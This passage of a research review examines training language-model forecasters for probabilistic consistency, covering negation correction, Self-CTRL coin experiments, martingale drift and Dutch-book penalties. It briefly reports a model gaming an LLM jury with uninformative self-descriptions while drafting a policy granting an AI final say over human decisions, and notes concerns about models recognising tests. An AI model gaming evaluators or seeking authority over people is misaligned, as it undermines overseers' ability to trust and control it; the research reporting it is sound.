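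| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation reduced the negation violation by about 90% and the share of sets failing that check from 43% to 9%. Of the nine held-out checks, four improved and five got worse. Conjunction worsened most in relative terms, with the share of failing sets rising from 20% to 65%. The average violation across all ten checks rose by half, and the forecasts became less accurate.

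The negation correction may have pulled forecasts towards 0.5, which could help explain the pattern. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules perfectly and breaks only the "but" rule and the two conditional ones. (The conditional rule, for instance, would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5.) The correction worsened results most, in absolute terms, on those same three rules. It would pull forecasts towards 0.5 whenever the model gives low probabilities to both an event and its negation. If a model gives an event 0.1 and its negation 0.4, for example, the second answer implies 0.6 for the event, and the corrected forecast is 0.29, between the two.

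The same example shows how a correction with a guaranteed profit can reduce accuracy. If the event does not happen, the squared error for the pair falls from 0.37 to about 0.17. All of the improvement is on the negated question, where the model was badly wrong. On the original question, which is the one that gets scored, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.08. The correction treats both answers as equally trustworthy, but a model that struggles with negation is likely to be worse on the negated question.

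The other corrections did better than the summary by Paleka and colleagues suggests. They report no reliable improvement in accuracy or on held-out checks, which is true of the experiments taken together. The paraphrase correction, however, improved eight of nine held-out checks and lowered the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.175. Expected evidence lowered the average violation on all ten checks, with a Brier score of 0.173. (The share of negation sets that failed still rose, from 43% to 53%, so there were more violations but smaller ones.)

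It is doubtful that the probability rules caused this improvement. The paraphrase correction averages the forecasts for two wordings of a question on the log-odds scale, and averaging noisy forecasts usually makes them more accurate and can make them more consistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) averaged ten independent runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster on each question without applying any rule. The Brier score fell by 6.6%, and the squared error on the negation rule fell by 76%. Paleka and colleagues had no such control, but they suggest comparing the expected evidence correction with a model that considers the same related questions in its reasoning before it answers.

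### What the correction implies for training

ArbitrageForecaster changes GPT-4o-mini's answers after the model has given them and leaves its weights the same, so the model could not have learned anything about negation that carried over to conjunction. ArbitrageForecaster's failure on held-out checks is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on negation would fail them. Training changes weights that all answers share, which could make answers more or less consistent with the other rules.

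The experiment shows that forecasts can come much closer to satisfying one rule while moving away from five others. A negation loss by itself cannot rule out that outcome. Paleka and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on the output of its own nested ArbitrageForecaster, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from the results of its own search. This would remove the extra computation when the model answers. But a model that learned to reproduce the negation-corrected forecasts exactly would also reproduce their greater inconsistency on conjunctions and their worse Brier score.

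They recognize that a model may learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better. They suggest drawing a random selection of rules for each training question and training an adversary to look for checks the model is likely to fail. They expect a bad forecaster to find it hard to satisfy many rules at once. The 0.5 forecaster only partly supports this, since it would pass any selection of rules that left out "but" and the conditionals.

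### Training on outcomes alone

A forecaster can also become more consistent when nobody asks it to. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, followed by 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. Most of the training was open-ended. The model might have to name the next prime minister of Ukraine and state a probability $q$ that its answer is right. The reward was

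$$\begin{cases} 1 + 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The extra 1 for a right answer encourages the model to guess on hard questions. When Chandak and colleagues left it out, the model replied "Unknown" with a probability near zero about 40% of the time. For yes/no questions, the reward was the negative of the Brier score. No term in the reward compared one answer with another, so all ten of Paleka and colleagues' rules count as held out.

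Chandak and colleagues tested the model on those rules before and after training, using questions that resolve by 2028:

| Check | Arbitrage violation, before → after | Change | Change, frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.016 → 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | 0.010 → 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 → 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| But | 0.040 → 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
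| And-or | 0.033 → 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 → 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| Conditional | 0.039 → 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Disjunction | 0.022 → 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| Chained conditional | 0.036 → 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| Negation | 0.043 → 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| All ten | 0.031 → 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

(The main text of the paper gives overall improvements of 44% and 19%, which do not match its own table.)

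Arbitrage violations fell for nine of the ten rules, and the average excluding negation fell by about a quarter. This is a real gain on rules that were not explicitly part of the training. Some gain is to be expected, because a forecaster gets its best expected Brier score by stating the true probability, and true probabilities are coherent.

But the model became clearly worse at following the negation rule, the simplest of the ten. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.70 for an event and its negation would produce a violation of 0.043. After training, the average violation corresponded to forecasts of 0.5 and 0.74. This could not happen if all the model's answers came from one improved probability distribution.

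One explanation is that the model improved unevenly. News questions are about who will win or what will happen, and hardly ever about what will not happen. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a very likely event and 0.4 to its negation. If training raises the first forecast to 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged, the model becomes more accurate but less consistent. The LoCo model trained only on implication showed a similar gap between plain and negated statements. Skills did not transfer freely between question formats either. A version of the model that Chandak and colleagues trained only on open-ended questions did not improve on yes/no questions from Metaculus.

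Another possibility is that the training made the model state lower probabilities in general. The average reward is highest when $q$ equals the chance that the answer is right, and that chance is small on hard open-ended questions. In one of the smaller experiments, Qwen3-8B answered only 19.3% of such questions correctly before training and 22.4% after. If the model also stated lower probabilities on yes/no questions, this would affect some rules more than others. For example, if a set of coherent forecasts were multiplied by 0.8, the paraphrase, consequence, conjunction, disjunction, and-or and "but" rules would still hold exactly. But the probabilities of an event and its negation would sum to 0.8, and the conditional rules would break because they compare a product of several forecasts with a single one.

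The results roughly follow this pattern. The model got worse on negation, barely improved on the two conditional rules, and improved most on conjunction and consequence. The disjunction result fits less well. The 2,000 yes/no questions should have worked against such a habit, but they made up less than 4% of the training data. The violation scores can't show whether the model has this habit because they measure only the size of each gap, not its direction. Anyone with the raw forecasts could check whether the model's probabilities for an event and its negation now tend to sum to less than 1.

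The experiment compares one model before and after one training run, so it is also unclear how much of the change would recur with another model or mix of questions.

### Adding a consistency term

If rewarding outcomes alone doesn't fix negation errors, the obvious next step is to reward consistency too. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed something close to this in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. They worry that outcome rewards are too easy to earn, because a model that answers 100% to a question that happens to resolve "yes" gets the full reward however bad its reasoning was. They therefore want extra rewards for good reasoning and for accurate answers to related questions. For example, a model that forecasts an election would also have to forecast whether the candidate will lead the polls in October. They argue that a model that understands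 the situation should do well on the whole group of questions.

They cite an encouraging case from a Metaculus competition for AI forecasters. The winning system did better by considering options that the question left out. When asked whether the first quarter of negative growth would come in the autumn, it also considered the summer and the winter.

The proposal is meant to improve coherence, but its reward does not measure it. The reward scores the answer to each related question against that question's outcome, so it penalizes two contradictory answers only for their separate errors. Lee and colleagues did not test the proposal experimentally.

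Yuan and colleagues come closest to testing the idea, although they penalise contradictions directly. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that can search the news. For each question, another model wrote related ones: its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The forecaster answered each question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then received the whole group, about seven questions on average, along with the forecasts and their reasoning, and revised each probability.

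Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned this second model with a loss made of three roughly equal parts. One was the Brier score on the original questions. Another was the squared distance from the GPT-5.1 forecasts, which discourages needless changes. The third was a consistency loss:

$$\bigl(\hat p_A + \hat p_{\text{not }A} - 1\bigr)^2, \qquad \Bigl(\sum_i \hat p_i - 1\Bigr)^2, \qquad \max(\hat p_A - \hat p_B,\ 0),$$

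for negations, for sets of alternatives and for pairs where A implies B. The outcomes and the GPT-5.1 forecasts both act as anchors here, so answering 0.5 to everything would be costly.

The test used 1,587 questions released from May to July 2026, after the second model was released. The table compares the full method with versions that each lack one component and with simpler methods. All figures are changes from the original GPT-5.1 forecasts.

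| Method | Brier score | Negation and alternatives | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the consistency loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related ones | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts, no training | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
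| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Without the consistency loss, violations fell only about half as far, but accuracy, measured by the Brier score, was just as good. The accuracy came mostly from training the second model on outcomes using the written reasoning, which shows which of two conflicting forecasts has better evidence. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set can never worsen the group's total Brier score, but it helped only a little on the original questions. When GPT-5.1 was told to reconcile its forecasts without access to the reasoning, the results were perfectly coherent but less accurate than its first forecasts.

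These comparisons are more direct evidence about the link between consistency and accuracy than the correlations across models. When consistency changed greatly, accuracy improved, worsened or stayed the same, depending on how the forecasts were made to agree.

These results are weaker evidence about whether the model holds one set of beliefs. Yuan and colleagues tested only the kinds of rule they trained on, and left out conjunctions and conditionals. Their model also receives the related forecasts together, so it can make them consistent without having held consistent beliefs beforehand. The version given ten runs of the same question comes closest to a held-out test, because its consistency loss penalised only disagreement among those runs. Its squared error on negation fell by 72%, but plain averaging, with no training, reduced the error by 76%. On sets of alternatives, the error fell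 by 57% with the trained version and by 21% with averaging. However, that version was also trained on outcomes, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that training from the effect of the consistency loss.

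## Matching stated probabilities to the model's own samples and later beliefs

The ten probability rules relate a model's stated probabilities to one another, but a stated probability can also be compared with what the model does. If a model gives a coin a 70% chance of landing heads, about 70% of the flips it generates for that coin should be heads.

### Stating the bias of a coin

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to make its stated probabilities agree with its own samples. They made up 100 named coins, each with a hidden probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. In one prompt, they asked the model to write out 100 flips of a given coin. In another, they asked for a short Python function that returns the coin's probabilities of heads and tails.

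Pres and colleagues began with ordinary fine-tuning. For 50 fully supervised coins, the training data included both flips and functions with the correct probabilities. For the other 50, it included only flips. They then used 40 of the flips-only coins, which they call experimental, for consistency training and held out the remaining 10.

In consistency training, the model writes a set of flips for a coin and, separately, ten versions of the function. If the flips contain $h$ heads and $t$ tails, a version that states a probability $p$ of heads earns the reward

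$$\frac{h \log p + t \log (1-p)}{h+t}.$$

This is the log likelihood of the flips under the stated bias, averaged per flip. It is highest when $p$ equals the share of heads. For 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated bias of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. Training raises the probability of the versions that score above the group's average and never uses the coin's true bias.

A model could earn the maximum reward of 0 by writing only heads and stating a probability of 1. To prevent this, the reward changes only the stated probabilities, and a second training term keeps the flips close to a sample the model wrote before consistency training began, rather than to known truth.

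Pres and colleagues measure the fit between stated and actual biases with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for stating the average bias for every coin. On the experimental coins, consistency training raised the fit to the model's own flips from −0.23, which is worse than stating the average, to 0.65. The fit to the true biases also rose, from −0.40 to 0.60, because the model had learned its flips from real samples of the coins. If it had learned to flip them wrongly, the same reward would have taught it to state the wrong biases.

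### What the held-out coins show

On the 10 coins held out of consistency training, the fit to the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. For comparison, Pres and colleagues trained another model on the true biases of the other 90 coins, and its fit to its own flips reached 0.62. That model matched the true biases of the held-out coins slightly better, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.63 for the consistency-trained model.

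These differences are too small to rank the two methods, given ten coins and one training run. The measure is noisy, because the held-out and experimental coins had fits of 0.24 and −0.23 before consistency training, when they had received the same treatment. A fit of 0.63 is not very precise either. The held-out coins' probabilities are evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, so this fit corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15.

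The improvement still shows that the model did more than memorise 40 answers. No training example stated the bias of a held-out coin, so the model had to recover it from what it had learned about the flips, and consistency training on other coins made it better at this. This ability connects two quite different outputs, a string of letters and a number.

The experiment covers only one hidden quantity and one way of asking for it. If the model stores a single bias for each coin, it should also be able to identify which of two coins lands heads more often, and it should assign a probability of 0.49 to two heads in a row from a coin with a bias of 0.7. Pres and colleagues did not test such questions. They did not test even the negation rule, since the function's format computes the probability of tails as 1 − $p$.

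Their second experiment shows the advantage of the exact reward used with the coins. The model described which requests it would refuse, and a jury of language models scored whether its responses followed the description. When another model wrote requests that should be refused according to the description, the trained model refused 92% of them, up from 36%. But some descriptions matched the responses because they had become uninformative. When asked which requests about human control over AI it would refuse, the trained model said it would not explain how to hack credit card systems. It then drafted a company policy that gave an AI assistant final say over product priorities, and the jury gave the description and response a perfect score.

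### The case for optimising consistency directly

Self-CTRL implements part of the programme in the 2026 position paper by Pres and colleagues, with which it shares four authors. Pres and colleagues propose optimising agreement between answers directly to address sycophancy, inaccurate self-descriptions and contradictory facts, instead of patching each failure with new data.

The paper describes two other methods besides adding a consistency penalty to the usual objective. A developer can impose consistency as a hard constraint, usually by discarding inconsistent answers when the model is in use. Or the developer can find the consistent set of answers closest to the model's current ones and train the model towards it. In practice this often means sampling answers, keeping the consistent ones and fine-tuning on them.

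In one of the paper's examples, a model estimates its chance of solving a problem before it tries. If it gives 0.7 but solves the problem in only four of ten attempts, its estimate poorly matches its success rate. Unlike the coin reward, this check needs an outside source of truth to grade the attempts.

One objection is that the difficulty has only moved, since somebody still has to write the consistency rule and find related questions. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is easier than producing consistent answers from scratch. They leave open how much performance a model might lose on tasks where its answers should vary with context. They also consider the safety concern that strong pressure on a model to describe itself consistently could give it a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognise when it is being tested. They reply that a model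 that describes itself accurately should be easier to oversee, though they still want tests for deception.

The Self-CTRL paper claims less than the position paper about how far such training will generalise. It calls consistency training a targeted tool and does not claim that the training could make a model consistent in every domain.

### Today's probability and tomorrow's

A forecaster's probability today should also equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, which is called the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 0.6 chance of winning, and a poll due tomorrow is equally likely to be good or bad for it. If a good poll would raise the forecast to 0.8, a bad one has to lower it to 0.4, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A forecaster who would stay at 0.6 after a bad poll expects to be at 0.7 on average tomorrow, and so should already say 0.7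 today.

The martingale property extends the expected evidence rule over time. It applies to the forecasts a forecaster later makes, whereas the rule applies to answers to hypothetical questions, such as "if the poll is good, how likely is a win?"

If a reasoner is coherent, nobody should be able to predict from its current belief alone which way it will change its mind. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a judge model rate a language model's belief at the start and end of its reasoning, then regressing the change on the starting belief. A coherent reasoner's slope would be zero. If beliefs of 0.8 tend to become 0.9 and beliefs of 0.2 tend to become 0.1, the slope is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. On event forecasts, disputed opinions and decisions about conference papers, the models' beliefs usually moved further in the direction they already leaned. Where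 the truth was known, a stronger tendency to do this went with less accurate answers.

He and colleagues only measured the problem. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to correct it by training a model using only its own answers, without a Bayesian teacher to imitate.

### Drift over repeated answers

The researchers have a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one text. They prompt it to weigh the options and then write a list of letters, each drawn independently according to those weights. Before each letter, they can read the exact probability the model gives each option, so one question yields a series of beliefs.

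Suppose a model chooses between A and B and gives A a probability of 0.6 for its first answer. If it writes A, it gives A 0.8 for the second answer, and if it writes B, it gives A 0.3. Its expected probability of A for the second answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as for the first, so the martingale property holds even though the probability changes after either answer. If it gave A only 0.1 after writing B, the expected probability would be 0.52, a drift of 0.08.

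On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues shortened this phase without any training by asking the question in the ordinary way several times and putting those answers, which they call seed answers, at the start of the list.

Their fine-tuning method aims to remove the early drift from the model itself. Let $\hat p^{(k)}$ be the model's estimated probabilities for the $k$-th answer from now, averaged over sampled continuations. The self-consistency loss is

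$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = \mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\left[H\bigl(\hat p^{(k_2)},\, \hat p^{(k_1)}\bigr)\right],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy and training holds the later prediction $\hat p^{(k_2)}$ fixed as the target. In the example with the drift, the loss would pull the first probability from 0.6 towards 0.52. Training compared answers up to six places ahead.

Kim and colleagues prove that the martingale property holds approximately if the loss makes the earlier and later predictions close enough. The proof assumes the predictions are close at every distance, but training covered only short ones. The proof also doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. A model that always gave every option the same probability would have no drift, and the loss contains no labels to rule out such a model.

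### Stable beliefs and accurate ones

The loss is based on the assumption that the beliefs a model settles into are better targets than those it starts with. The results give some reason to doubt this. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy followed by its calibration error, both in per cent. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

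| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78.0 / 10.7 | 80.5 / 12.5 | 61.2 / 24.6 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0 / 12.7 | 62.6 / 16.2 | 46.0 / 17.6 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0 / 19.7 | 80.7 / 12.6 | 61.2 / 12.8 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78.0 / 11.4 | 81.5 / 19.4 | 62.3 / 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0 / 6.7 | 80.5 / 8.5 | 62.2 / 15.7 |

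Before fine-tuning, the model's repeated answers gave a much less accurate result than asking once, unless the prompt included seed answers. Seeds restored the accuracy, probably because they came from the ordinary question. The model remained accurate after fine-tuning, but Kim and colleagues report this only with seeds in the prompt. They don't report the fine-tuned model's accuracy without seeds, which is the most interesting case because the training was supposed to make seeds unnecessary.

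With five seeds, the fine-tuned model's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the ordinary question on all three datasets, but with one seed they were worse on two of them. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing drift makes a model more consistent but does not ensure that it is well calibrated.

The reduction in drift carried over to other subjects. Training used only a few CommonsenseQA questions, in 20 groups for Llama and 12 for the open model OLMo-3-7B. Drift also fell on AI2-ARC, which contains science questions, and on TinyMMLU, a small sample of a broad exam. This result goes beyond the paper's theory, which covers only new questions of the same kind as those in training.

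However, the format stayed the same throughout, with a multiple-choice question and a list of letters. The model may have learned a habit tied to that format, beginning the list the way it would have continued it. Such a habit would work for any subject without requiring coherent beliefs about it. Kim and colleagues also looked for drift in the larger OLMo-3.1-32B's written solutions to maths and science problems. They found a similar early drift and reduced it with seeds, but did not fine-tune that model.

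A stricter test would be to give the fine-tuned model real evidence, such as a news report about an event it had forecast, and check whether its revised probabilities still averaged out to its original one. The regression from He and colleagues could measure that, but nobody has yet applied it to a model trained with this loss.

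## Guaranteed betting profit as a measure and a proposed penalty

The consistency losses described so far each cover a few relations between answers, such as the forecasts for an event and its negation summing to 1. By de Finetti's theorem, forecasts for a chosen set of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit against the forecaster, can be made against them. This condition covers every relation among the events at once.

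### The linear program

To find the largest certain profit, one first lists the outcomes that the events can tell apart. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$. A stake of $b_i$ costs $b_i p_i$ and pays $b_i$ if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute

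$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The inner minimum is the bettor's result in the worst outcome, and the maximum picks the bets that make this worst result as good as possible. The limit on the stakes keeps the profit finite. Standard software solves such a program quickly unless the list of outcomes is very long. (Ten unrelated yes/no events already distinguish 1,024 outcomes.)

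Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.7 to its negation. A bettor stakes 0.5 against each. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the first bet and wins 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on the second. If it does not happen, the bettor wins 0.25 on the first and loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on the second. The profit is 0.10 either way.

The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.4 and 0.6, each 0.1 away from the stated number. The guaranteed profit is also 0.1, because it always equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of forecasts, measured as the largest gap on any single event.

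One half of the proof shows that the bettor cannot do better. Suppose a coherent set of forecasts $q$ differs from $p$ by at most $d$ on every event. If $q$ gave the true probabilities, a stake of $b_i$ would earn $b_i(q_i - p_i)$ on average, which is at most $|b_i|\,d$. All the bets together would earn at most $d$ on average, and the guaranteed profit cannot exceed this average.

The other half treats the problem as a game in which an opponent picks a probability distribution and the bettor picks the bets. If the opponent moves first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap and earns that gap on average. The opponent therefore picks the distribution whose largest gap is smallest. By the minimax theorem, the game has the same value whoever moves first, so the bettor can bet first and still secure that gap whatever the outcome. Dragonevskiy, in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*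 (2026), treats the equivalence as a known result from earlier work on probabilistic logic.

A guaranteed profit of 0.1 per unit staked means that at least one forecast has to move by 0.1 or more before the set is coherent. This measure doesn't depend on how close the forecasts are to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation allow a profit of 0.05, and so do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, which score more than five times worse on Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric. Guaranteed profit also reflects only the worst inconsistency. If the forecaster makes a second, equally large mistake about an unrelated event, the profit per unit staked doesn't change.

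The second property matters for training because the profit changes only when the forecasts used in the winning bets change. In the example, lowering either forecast by 0.01 reduces the profit by 0.005. A smaller contradiction elsewhere in the set would receive no training signal until the larger one had shrunk to its size.

### Correcting the set without correcting each forecast

Moving the forecasts from 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.4 and 0.6 lowers their total squared error by 0.02, whichever way the event turns out:

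| Squared error, before → after | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the event | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.25 → 0.16 |
| Forecast for its negation | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.09 → 0.16 |
| Total | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.34 → 0.32 |

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No set of forecasts improves on a coherent set in this way. The result holds for squared error and every other proper scoring rule, meaning a continuous penalty whose expected value is lowest when forecasters state the probability they believe. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to some rules that do not simply add up a score for each event.

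For squared error, the reason is geometric. The two forecasts form a point in the plane, and the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Coherent forecasts lie on the line segment between those outcomes. The stated forecasts, (0.5, 0.7), lie off that segment, and the closest point on it is (0.4, 0.6). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each outcome by the squared length of the move, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

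With more events, the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. Predd and colleagues discuss a forecaster who gives 0.95 to an event E and 0.55 to an event F that must happen whenever E does. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 for both. Moving to them reduces the total squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only F happens.

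But the guarantee covers only the total. In each column of the table, one of the two forecasts gets worse, and nobody knows beforehand which one. If only the forecast for the event counts, moving it from 0.5 to 0.4 helps on average only when the event's true probability is below 0.45, and we cannot tell from the contradiction whether it is. This is why a corrector such as ArbitrageForecaster, which keeps the corrected forecast for the original question and discards the rest, can make forecasts more coherent without making them more accurate. This also fits the small gain Yuan and colleagues got on their original questions by moving to the nearest coherent forecasts.

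Making forecasts coherent should improve accuracy when every question in the set is scored, and it mostly does. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, took sets of related questions and randomly assigned each question to one of four language models. Kotawala had first made each model's own forecasts coherent, so any contradiction came from combining them. The combined forecasts were incoherent on 66% of the negation pairs and 94% of the sets of alternatives. Replacing them with the nearest coherent forecasts lowered the Brier score by 0.014 on negation pairs, 0.008 on conjunctions and 0.005 on sets of alternatives. Most of the improvement came from the quarter of sets that were furthest from coherence.

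On disjunctions, the Brier score rose by 0.003, a difference small enough to be chance. But by the theorem, the score cannot rise at all if the recorded outcomes are logically consistent. Some of them must therefore have been inconsistent, for example with A recorded as having happened and "A or B" as not having happened. Kotawala gives the same explanation.

Other repairs also leave the model unchanged. Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) process a model's outputs to remove the contradictions that Dutch books and money pumps exploit. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* describes asking a model how confident it is in its answer and, separately, in rival answers it has made up, then dividing its confidence in its own answer by the total. If the model gave 0.9 to its own answer and 0.6 and 0.5 to two rivals, its confidence would drop to 0.45.

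### Penalties from representation theorems

Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit, along with similar measures for choices, as a penalty during training. These penalties come from representation theorems, which state that behaviour obeys certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective would produce it. In de Finetti's theorem, the "objective" is a probability distribution. Like other consistency losses, these penalties need no labelled answers.

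The theorem for choices is Afriat's. The model receives a budget and a list of prices and decides how much of each good to buy. If it buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much. Suppose it has $10 to spend on apples and bread:

| Prices | Bought | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|
| apples $1, loaves $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
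| apples $2, loaves $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other bundle and had $2 left over, so it has revealed a preference for each bundle over the other. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids this and longer cycles like it, so it works as a transitivity rule for preferences inferred from purchases. By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of choices obeys the axiom if and only if there is a utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget. If such a function exists, there is also one that is continuous, concave and always increasing with more goods.

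The axiom is either satisfied or violated, which provides little signal for training, so Andrews suggests a graded measure, the critical cost efficiency index. The index is the largest fraction $e$ at which no contradiction remains when only bundles costing at most $e$ times the budget count as affordable. In the example the index is 0.8, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The index can miss a contradiction when a rival bundle costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that randomly drawn prices avoid this with probability one, provided the model spends its whole budget. A third penalty, based on a theorem by Echenique and Saito, tests whether investment choices fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function.

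It isn't clear how much the Afriat penalty would have to correct. Andrews cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the index without such training. But their tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, and richer choices would be a harder test.

### What "if and only if" guarantees

The theorems show that a forecaster with a single probability distribution will always pass the test. More usefully, they also show that if the answers pass, such a distribution exists, so no further test of the same answers can find a contradiction.

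Separate checks can miss incoherence that appears only when forecasts are considered together. Suppose three candidates are running for one seat and the model gives each a 0.5 chance. Any two of these forecasts are coherent together, since they sum to 1, so a researcher who tested the candidates only in pairs would find nothing wrong. But all three sum to 1.5. A bettor could sell, at the model's odds, a bet on each candidate that pays 1/3 if that candidate wins. The bettor would collect 0.5 in total and pay out 1/3, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.17.

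The guarantee covers only the answers the model has given. If the model has been asked about only two of the candidates, its answers allow no guaranteed profit. De Finetti's theorem implies that a coherent answer about the third candidate exists, namely 0, but the model may not give it. Andrews and Sarkar point out that the guaranteed profit can only rise or stay the same as events are added. A profit of zero on the training questions therefore doesn't show that the model will answer other questions coherently.

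Passing the test also does not make the objective a good one. Many utility functions can fit the same purchases, and Andrews recommends the penalties only as a supplement to other training signals. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) uses incoherence to bound calibration error without labels, and acknowledges that the same limitation applies to its bounds.

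The set of questions also determines how easy the test is. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking nearly always stated a confidence close to 1. This looked consistent on two-step questions, where its confidences violated the product rule by only 0.06 on average because 1 × 1 = 1. But its confidences in different answers to the same question, which should sum to 1, were off by about 5. A penalty based only on the product rule would have corrected little of this.

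### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews did not train a model with any of these penalties. Andrews and Sarkar applied the first of them as a measure, using forecasts of stock returns. They chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date, showed each model the previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next one. They divided the returns by their recent standard deviation and sorted them into four bins: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Each selection of one, two or three bins defines an event, giving 2<sup>4</sup> − 2 = 14 events. The model answered each question in a separate session.

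In one unusually incoherent case, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. A bettor who staked a third on each of the first two events and a third against the last would make 0.0111 whatever the stock did.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a typical stock and date, at least one of the Mistral model's answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make its answers coherent. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions were small but too large to be explained by rounding, which could account for a profit of at most 0.00005 because its answers had four decimal places.

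The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Nobody can predict daily stock returns very well, so even a good forecaster could not score much better than the others. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Like the correlations that Paleka and colleagues found, this does not show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Several of the models may also have seen the outcomes in their training data.

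The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar had picked partly because it seemed especially coherent. Adding questions about combinations of events on two stocks, or on several days, raised the profit. Some rise is expected when there are more questions to bet on, so they also compared sets with the same number of questions. The profit was higher when the questions were more closely linked, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

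### Irrelevant remarks and extra information

A remark irrelevant to the forecast could make the answers much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven such remarks, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and one about a phone battery at 70%. Most raised the guaranteed profit, and the worst raised it about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%, and when the user said they felt optimistic.

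This could happen because the gut-feeling remark in each session refers to whichever event the question is about. Without the remark, the model might give 0.3 to an event and 0.7 to its negation. If the remark raises the first forecast to 0.4 and the second stays the same, the two sum to 1.1. The remark would not harm coherence if the model treated it as evidence about the stock, because the model would then have to raise one forecast and lower the other.

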